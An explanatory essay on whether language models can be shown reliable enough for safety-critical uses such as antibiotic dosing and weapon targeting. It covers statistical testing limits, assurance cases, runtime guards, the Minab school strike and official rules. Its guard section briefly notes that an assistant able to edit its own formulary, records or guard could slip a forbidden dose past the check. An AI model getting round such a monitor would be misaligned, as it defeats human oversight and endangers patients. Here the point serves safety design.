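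The hospital could test the assistant and the checker separately and multiply their error rates, but this doesn't reduce the testing needed if the checker is tested on the assistant's own errors. Suppose the assistant gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, and the checker misses one wrong answer in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected wrong dose in a million answers, provided the checker's miss rate is for the assistant's own errors. Testing the checker takes 3,000 of those errors, and collecting them takes about 3 million answers, the same test the hospital was trying to avoid. Planted errors are much easier to collect, but they may also be easier to catch.

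Butler and Finelli found the same problem in systems that run several versions of a program. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability about a thousandfold.

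### Where a language model breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system stays the same. Each of these is hard to meet with a language model.

Repeated runs can make a test look larger than it is. Suppose the hospital tests 3,000 patients' cases 1,000 times each and gets 3 million correct doses. The repeats are informative if the assistant's errors are random, but they add almost nothing if it always fails on certain patients. In that case, the test covers only 3,000 patients and can rule out only problems that affect more than one patient in 1,000. Running each case once and assuming the result will hold is also a mistake, because a model that gives the right dose today may give a wrong one tomorrow. The safest design uses a new patient for every trial, chosen at random from the hospital's real caseload,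 with the same settings and server load as in normal use.

The mix of patients can also change. Suppose the assistant never fails on patients with healthy kidneys and fails once in 1,000 on those with failing kidneys. If 1% of the test patients have failing kidneys, the overall rate is one in 100,000. If the hospital then uses the assistant in its kidney ward, where nearly every patient has failing kidneys, the rate rises to nearly one in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers had no method for converting a reliability figure for one setting into a figure for another. Once doctors trust the assistant, they may also start asking it different kinds of questions, which tests run before its introduction could not have sampled.

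Updates are probably the most damaging of these problems. At 100 doses an hour, the hospital would take nearly three and a half years to reach 3 million doses. If the provider replaces the model every three months, each version handles only about 219,000. Even if a version makes no errors, its record supports a claim of no better than one error in about 73,000 doses, and the count starts again with the next version. The old record is some evidence about the new model if the two are similar, but Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

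### How conventional software earns confidence

If testing can't establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers need another reason to believe that an aircraft's software is safe. They get it mainly from assurance, the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system for a stated use.

Software assurance differs from hardware assurance because software doesn't wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning they come from mistakes people made when specifying, designing or changing it. The IEC cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The study traced 44% of the incidents to the specification and found that more than 60% of the failures were built into the systems before they went into service.

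Engineers therefore look for mistakes at every stage. They list the ways the system could cause harm, write requirements to prevent them, and check that the design meets the requirements and the code follows the design. They review the code, test it and sometimes prove properties of it. A dosing program might contain a line that limits the dose to 250 mg when kidney function falls below a threshold. A reviewer can trace that line to the requirement it serves and confirm that no other part of the program overrides it.

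In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby describe the goal as near-complete understanding of how the critical parts behave. Testing can then build on the confidence this understanding provides. Suppose analysis leaves engineers 90% sure that a program has no dangerous fault, and the program then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. Whatever failure rate a fault would cause, the chance of another 1,000 hours without failure is at least 97%, compared with 50% for someone who started with no opinion. The chance of another 10,000 hours without failure is at least 93%.

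The 90% figure is the weak point. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on every previous project. After n successes in n projects, someone with no other information should put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten projects. In 2011 they called it "astonishing" that specialists still could not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proves about the finished system. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing, even though it highly recommends such testing for SIL 4.

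Expensive safety analyses can also be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks what regulators should do given that this happens "so often", and says dishonesty is not the reason. Unreliable safety claims are therefore a problem for conventional systems as well as for AI. Some complex software has still been extremely reliable in use. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990.

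### Why this does not carry over to machine learning

Bloomfield and Rushby judge near-complete understanding to be infeasible for systems based on machine learning. A language model has no line of code that limits the dose for patients with failing kidneys. Whatever it has learned about kidneys is spread over billions of numbers set by a training algorithm, and nobody wrote a requirement for any of them. Reviewers can use tools that read a model's activations to get an indication that an answer is doubtful, but not to predict what the model will output for every possible patient. Without near-complete understanding, engineers have no good grounds for a figure like the 90% above and have to rely on testing.

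People who write the standards seem to agree. Peter Ladkin, a system-safety specialist, wrote on a mailing list in July 2025 that nobody he knew working on the next edition of IEC 61508 saw any way for a deep neural network to meet the standard's software requirements. Many of them were also working on ISO/IEC 22440, a separate document on using such networks in critical systems by encapsulating them.

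Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend placing as little trust as possible in the learned component and surrounding it with simpler parts, which they call guards. Engineers can assure some of these guards in the conventional way. In the hospital, a short program like the formulary lookup described earlier could be the guard, blocking any dose above the limit for the patient's kidney function.

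This greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. If the assistant suggests an excessive dose once in 100 answers, and the hospital wants one to get through in at most one in a million answers, the guard may miss one in 10,000 excessive doses. By the rule of three, showing that it meets this limit takes 30,000 tests on excessive doses without a miss. A computer could run them in minutes, because the correct result for each test can be looked up in a table. Engineers could also prove that the program applies the limit correctly, so the remaining doubt would be whether the table and the patient's record are right.

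A guard protects only against hazards it can detect. This one would pass a dose too low to cure the infection unless the hospital also set a minimum. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a deeper problem with guards that must interpret the world. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to detect them, and usually needs machine learning to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing the trust placed in such guards, for example by using several different kinds of detector. A hospital would have the same problem if the kidney result appeared only in a scanned letter that another language model had to read.

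### Language models as authors of safety arguments

Engineers often set out their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. An assurance case can run to hundreds of pages and take months to write, and some researchers want language models to help produce or assess them. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for evidence that language models do this well.

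Graydon and Lehman found 14 works. Seven proposed using models to write arguments or parts of them, six to look for "defeaters" (reasons an argument might fail), and four to translate parts of an argument into formal notation. Some proposed more than one use. Only eight included a study of how well the idea worked, and Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of those studies had demonstrated that it did.

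Four studies tested a model's knowledge of the notation that engineers use for such arguments. The answers are in manuals available online, and knowing the notation is not enough to judge whether an aircraft is safe. Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. In one, a model had to find defeaters for 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and fully matched more than half of them. But the examples in these tests were older than the models, which may have seen them in training. They were also small and academic, and lacked much of what a real safety case needs.

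More broadly, Graydon and Lehman object to the argument that people make mistakes, so automation must be an improvement. An engineer who supervises a model's draft does a different job from one who writes the argument, and nobody had measured how well people do it. Writing the argument also makes the engineer think about how the system could fail. A convincing draft from a model may reduce that thinking, while the typing it saves was never most of the effort. That concern is consistent with the experiments in which doctors approved faulty drafts, although those doctors were answering patients' messages.

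Later work answers some of these objections. Seldon's *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (2025) compares safety documents written by models with those of experienced engineers. It uses descriptions of real systems rather than toy examples, but matching an engineer's document is still an indirect test of whether the system will be safe. The National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) describes a US project in which a generative AI tool drafted a chapter of a nuclear safety analysis. The tool retrieved and combined data from the project's authoritative engineering records, although the choice of models on the government's cloud service limited its performance. Such retrieval could save engineers a lot of clerical work and reduce copying errors, but it doesn't show that the tool would notice a hazard missing from the records.

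### When human error is a fair comparison

A common objection to these requirements is that people don't meet them either. If doctors prescribe a dangerous dose once in 1,000 orders, an assistant that does so once in 2,000 would prevent harm, and rejecting it because nobody can prove a rate of 10⁻⁹ would hurt patients. Littlewood and Strigini accepted a version of this argument in 1993, giving the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk.

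Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold for safety-critical AI. They argue that AI systems fail differently from people and less predictably, so the risk frameworks for technology should apply even when a system does a person's job. Unpredictable failures are a good reason to look beyond averages. One tired doctor puts a few patients at risk, while a fault in a popular model could give the same wrong dose in hundreds of hospitals on the same day. They are a weaker reason to ignore the human error rate altogether, because people already make dosing errors, and a hospital that refuses a safer system leaves its patients at higher risk.

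The comparison makes sense only if people do the job now. It isn't useful for an aircraft's flight controls or a reactor's shutdown system, where the AI would replace or interfere with equipment that is already far more reliable than a person.

The human rate is also much easier to test against. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly one person per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no more deadly. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 10 million hours, or 1/300 of what the aviation target requires.

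A hospital would have to count dangerous errors in the assistant's doses and in doctors' doses for the same kinds of patient. Suppose the true rates are one in 2,000 for the assistant and one in 1,000 for the doctors. At the usual 5% significance level, a randomized trial would need about 47,000 orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total number of orders would be nearly ten times the number of patients in the Kenyan trial described earlier. The hospital would also have to weigh the errors by severity, since an assistant that makes half as many mistakes could still cause more deaths.

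The comparison should include the checks on both sides. A doctor's orders already go to a pharmacist, so the baseline is the rate of wrong doses that reach patients, and adding the assistant may change how carefully the pharmacist looks. Graydon and Lehman make a related point about safety arguments, that a new tool should do at least as well as the relevant alternatives, including people with better checklists. For kidney patients, one alternative is a doctor whose ordering software displays the right row of the formulary. An assistant could easily beat a doctor working from memory and still do worse than a doctor with that software.

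## Which safety-critical uses are defensible, and with what safeguards?

A dosing assistant might be safe enough to advise a doctor but far too dangerous to connect to an infusion pump. Some engineers would allow neither use. The strictest proposal is *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference by Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies autonomous systems. Cummings wants governments to bar generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon until researchers can reliably predict hallucinations and developers have real-world test facilities. Cummings applies the same reasoning to every safety-critical system, which would include the dosing assistant even if it only gave advice.

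### The argument for a moratorium

Cummings sorts tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Keeping a drone level is a skill, and flying it within a set area is a matter of following rules. Conventional automation does both well. Making a new plan when the rules don't fit takes knowledge, and judging a situation full of unknowns takes expertise. Decisions about weapons can require expertise. In 1991, for example, the United States bombed an Iraqi plant with a sign in English saying it made baby milk. The US military called the sign a ruse and said the plant made biological weapons, and people still disagree about what it made.

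According to Cummings, generative AI can imitate this kind of judgment but can't exercise it reliably, and its hallucinations add uncertainty to decisions that already have too much. Human supervisors would not solve the problem, because operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and start following the machine. Cummings also thinks developers skipped the long period of testing in which engineers learn how a technology fails. Military drones were developed for 30 years before their first deployment, while generative AI had no military development and reached the market in about six years.

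Cummings acknowledges that a ban would make some failures harder to discover. For example, self-driving cars sometimes brake hard for obstacles that don't exist, and nobody knew how common this was until the cars were on public roads. Cummings proposes building test ranges where developers can expose a system to realistic conditions without endangering the public.

### What newer models change

Much of the paper's evidence concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. Cummings cites studies in which GPT-4 completed about 12% of planning tasks without substantial human help and found a correct route 10.3% of the time, or 14.7% with a technique for visualizing the map. In other studies, its hallucination rate was 28.6% in scientific writing and 58% on legal questions.

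Cummings's claim that generative AI can't do mathematics reliably has held up least well, since AI systems have now settled problems that had been open for decades. But the claim was about generative AI "on its own", and mathematicians could accept those results quickly because a proof checker had confirmed them.

Cummings's claim that neural networks give different outputs every time they run, even with the same input, was also mistaken from the start. Engineers can remove that variation, as Thinking Machines Lab did when it got 1,000 identical answers from a large model, but this does not make the answers right.

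The argument about hallucinations is weaker but still holds. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of Artificial Analysis's difficult factual questions wrong. Researchers can partly predict which answers will be wrong, but not reliably enough to approve an individual dose. Cummings's condition for lifting the ban has therefore not been met. But the paper gives no figure for how reliable the prediction must be, so developers could not tell when they had met it.

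Better models change the argument about supervision but do not remove it. If errors are rare, operators are less likely to be overwhelmed by false information but more likely to stop paying attention. The argument about testing hardly depends on the model, and frequent updates strengthen it because each new version needs new evidence.

### A ban or better testing?

Cummings seems to have changed position a few months later. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, recommends "rigorous governance and testing protocols rather than outright bans" for AI-enabled weapons.

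The two papers disagree less than that sentence suggests. The bans that Cummings rejects in the second paper would cover every kind of AI in weapons, including computer vision and programs that follow fixed rules. The paper still calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons, but it doesn't repeat the earlier call for a moratorium. Its main objection to bans, which also applies to that moratorium, is that they are impractical because the AI in a weapon can be the same AI that runs a smart home device or plans an airliner's route. A language model that drafts emails could likewise help select targets.

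Both papers recommend physical test ranges, and the second supports this with data on crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023. About half followed a possible false detection, typically when a car braked for nothing and another vehicle hit it from behind. Another third involved unexpected actions by other people. Developers had anticipated only the two remaining kinds, missed objects and bad plans, which together made up 17%. These are shares of crashes, so they don't measure how safe the cars were, and the cars' vision systems are not language models. Still, the data show how a simulation can omit the most common failures because its developers didn't anticipate them.

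Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reaches a different practical conclusion from similar worries. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, accepts that one could reasonably pause such weapons until someone develops proper methods for evaluating their reliability. But he expects the United States, China and Russia to reject a pause, partly because each would doubt that the others were keeping to it. He therefore recommends reducing the risk:

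- Militaries should limit the types of target a weapon can engage, and the area, duration and scale of its operations.
- The weapon should not be able to change these limits without human control.
- Developers should test it for one well-defined use, and validate it again after every significant update.
- Commanders should not use it if they cannot anticipate and control the effects of an attack.

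The last of these could amount to a moratorium in practice. Boulanin himself writes that nobody has robust methods for evaluating how reliable generative AI is, and a commander who cannot estimate a weapon's reliability will struggle to anticipate its effects.

Boulanin expects militaries to use generative AI first in support work, such as maintenance, logistics and intelligence analysis, because the technology falls short of their usual standards for critical weapon software. But support work can also be safety-critical. If a faulty summary leads an analyst to put a building on a target list, the error can kill people even though the software never controlled a weapon.

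### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts differ. Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults, according to the news station KEYT. The Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings by late November, so most of what is known about the causes comes from press reports that quote unnamed officials.

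The reports agree that the military relied on outdated intelligence. According to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, US Central Command took the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school lay within a Revolutionary Guard compound. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that satellite images showed the school had gained new walls and a separate entrance, and that Iranian business listings included it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. An official told KEYT that the failures went back years and involved several layers.

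Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled and checked the target list. In September, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarized a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on technology from Palantir, the company behind the military's Maven Smart System. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believes a person made the final decision.

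These accounts can all be true. If a database lists a school as part of a naval base, targeting software can recommend the school as a target without malfunctioning, and a reviewer who trusts the software may approve the recommendation. The hospital's formulary lookup would fail in the same way if a patient's record contained an outdated kidney test result.

Maven combines radar, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture and suggests how to carry out strikes, as the Pentagon's AI chief Cameron Stanley explained in a talk covered by the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Albergotti reports that language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarize documents for this larger system. None of these reports shows that a model's summary affected the choice of the school, or that a model hallucinated anything about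 it.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

### Why a person in the loop may not be enough

The strike is therefore weak evidence about hallucinations but better evidence about human review, because the reports describe several people or offices that could have caught the error. The US and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. Reviewers did not have to work at that speed, since the military had compiled many of the targets years earlier and would normally have checked them again a day or two before the attack. Even so, Steven Feldstein, a former US official,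 told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that more reviewers would solve the problem. In a press interview, she said that keeping a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation". If a model bases its conclusion on thousands of pieces of data, a person cannot go through them all to check whether the conclusion is wrong.

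A reviewer sometimes needs just one independent fact to catch an error, though Khlaaf is right about reviewers who can only retrace the model's work. A pharmacist with a new blood test can reject a 500 mg dose without knowing how the assistant arrived at it, and an up-to-date map might have been enough in Minab. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Human reviewers are a much stronger safeguard if their organization requires them to look up such facts and gives them time to do it.

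### The case for bounded use

People who favor using AI in these settings usually start with the failures of existing practice. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error in Minab, because it can take in far more information than human analysts, and that even an internet search could have prevented the strike. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that software will compare targets with services like Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Boulanin suggests that models that can interpret a whole scene might help weapons distinguish fighters from civilians or recognize a surrender.

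Military leaders more often emphasize speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the war, said AI tools helped commanders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Speed is a weaker argument for safety, because the time AI saves may be time reviewers would have used to find mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors if it simply copies current military tasks. He also said militaries don't get tools designed to protect civilians because they rarely ask for them. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes Palantir's new emphasis on civilian protection.

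The evidence for use in medicine is better. In the test of 91 prescribing errors described earlier, pharmacists working with a model did better than pharmacists or the model alone. Refusing to use such a tool could also harm patients by letting more wrong doses reach them.

Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, argues that even the most capable models cannot be trusted to operate safely without human supervision where a failure would cause harm. He wants systems that come with guarantees, and proposes spending $1.5 billion over five years on research into combining neural networks with older, rule-based AI. Supporters of bounded use can accept most of this, since they don't propose leaving the model unsupervised, but they have to show that something other than the model will stop its dangerous errors.

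One way to limit a model is to let it stop actions but never start them. A system that searches for signs of a school could put a strike on hold, and the hospital's assistant could hold a suspicious order that a doctor had written. A false alarm would then cause a delay, and a missed error would leave the patient no worse off than without the system, provided people don't check less carefully because it has raised no alarm. The system must also block the action, because a warning that people can ignore may prevent very little. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers fully followed fewer than a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed.

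### What an undetected error does

The hospital could use the same model in three ways, and an error that nobody notices would have different consequences in each:

| Design | What the assistant does | What happens to an undetected error | What has to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting with review | Writes an order or note for a doctor to sign | It enters the record, where later readers may rely on it | A doctor who compares the draft with the evidence |
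| Advice to an expert | Suggests a dose while the doctor is deciding | It becomes the doctor's own order | The doctor's independent judgment, then the pharmacist |
| Direct action | Sets the infusion pump | It reaches the patient, perhaps within minutes | A safeguard that acts before the pump does |

When an AI system acts directly, people have the least time to recover from its errors, so it needs the strongest safeguards. But more human involvement does not always make a design safer. Doctors who reviewed drafted replies to patients missed about two-thirds of the faulty ones, so a signature on a draft may be weak evidence that it is correct. Advice can be safer than a draft if the doctor writes down a dose before seeing the assistant's.

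The stakes also differ between uses of the same design. A draft letter about hospital parking needs little review, whereas a draft discharge summary that gives the wrong dose could injure a patient weeks later. A hospital should judge each task separately instead of approving "drafting" as a whole.

### A guard for the dose

Suppose the hospital lets its assistant order the fictional antibiotic without a doctor's signature. The assistant cannot contact the pharmacy itself. It can only fill in a form with the patient, drug, dose and time, and a short conventional program decides whether the order goes through. Engineers call such a program a runtime monitor, and it is an example of the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Assume that each patient should get one dose a day. The guard works as follows:

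1. It rejects the form if the patient or drug doesn't match the hospital's records.
2. It looks for a kidney test from the past two days. If it finds none, it holds the order instead of assuming that the kidneys are healthy.
3. It finds the right row of the formulary and blocks any dose that the row doesn't allow.
4. It checks what the patient has already received that day, and blocks an order that would exceed the daily limit.
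5. It sends every blocked or held order to the pharmacist, and sounds an alarm if nobody responds in time, because leaving an infection untreated is dangerous too.

| Order | Patient's situation | Guard's response | Safe result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 mg | Failing kidneys, tested today | Passes | Yes |
| 500 mg | Failing kidneys, tested today | Blocks | Yes |
| 500 mg | Failing kidneys, last tested a week ago | Holds | Yes |
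| 250 mg, second order today | Failing kidneys, tested today | Blocks | Yes |
| 500 mg | Failing kidneys, but another patient's healthy result is in the record | Passes | No |
| 250 mg | Failing kidneys and an allergy to the drug | Passes | No |

The fourth row shows why the guard needs a record of earlier orders. An assistant that repeats an order by mistake can give a patient far too much of the drug even if each dose is correct. The last row shows a hazard that no rule covers. The hospital can add an allergy check, but only if it anticipates the hazard.

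Suppose the assistant places 10,000 orders and 100 are wrong. The guard stops 90 of these and misses the other 10, which involve misfiled tests or hazards that no rule covers. It also holds 300 correct orders because the patients have no recent kidney test. The pharmacist has to review 390 orders, which takes 13 hours at two minutes each, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. The 300 patients also need blood tests.

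If the hospital instead relied on doctors to review all 10,000 orders, and they missed two-thirds of the wrong ones, about 67 wrong orders would get through. This comparison shows that letting the AI act directly with a good guard can be safer than having a careless reviewer check its drafts. It does not prove that guards are better, because the guard's figures are invented.

The guard works only because the assistant's output is narrow. A program can look up whether 250 mg is an allowed dose, but no short program can check whether a summary of a patient's history leaves out something important. The assistant also must not be able to edit the formulary, the kidney results or the guard itself, since changing any of them would let it get a forbidden dose through.

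Guards for weapons have the same limits. A simple program could enforce Boulanin's restrictions on area and duration by comparing coordinates and times. It would probably have allowed the strike on the school in Minab, because the coordinates lay inside a military compound on the target list. To stop the strike, the program would have needed an accurate list of schools or a rule that blocked targets whose intelligence was too old. That rule would resemble the hospital's two-day limit on kidney tests and would have to hold the strike until someone obtained a current image.

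### What official rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires providers to state the accuracy in the instructions. Neither article sets a maximum error rate.

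These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is official guidance for industry from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It covers computers that control physical equipment at sites such as dams and water treatment plants. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they may be too unreliable and can hallucinate.

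The agencies accept some uses of AI. Simpler machine learning models can work close to the equipment, for example by detecting signs that a part is about to fail. Language models typically belong on the business side, where they may analyze data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent connection back into the plant.

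For AI that does affect equipment, much of the advice resembles the hospital's guard. Operators should set limits for safe behavior and decide in advance when the plant will return to conventional automation or manual control. They should keep a person involved in active control, but the agencies warn that problems can escalate before that person notices. Workers need to keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI's output against other sensors or what they can see, hear and feel. The owner should first ask whether an established technology would do the job.

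This guidance is voluntary, and its central rule depends on what counts as making a decision. If an operator enters every valve setting a language model recommends without looking at another gauge, the model is in effect making the safety decisions that the agencies say it should not make, even though the operator formally makes them. A hospital can look for the same problem by counting how often its doctors change the dose the assistant recommends, and by testing whether they change it when it is wrong.
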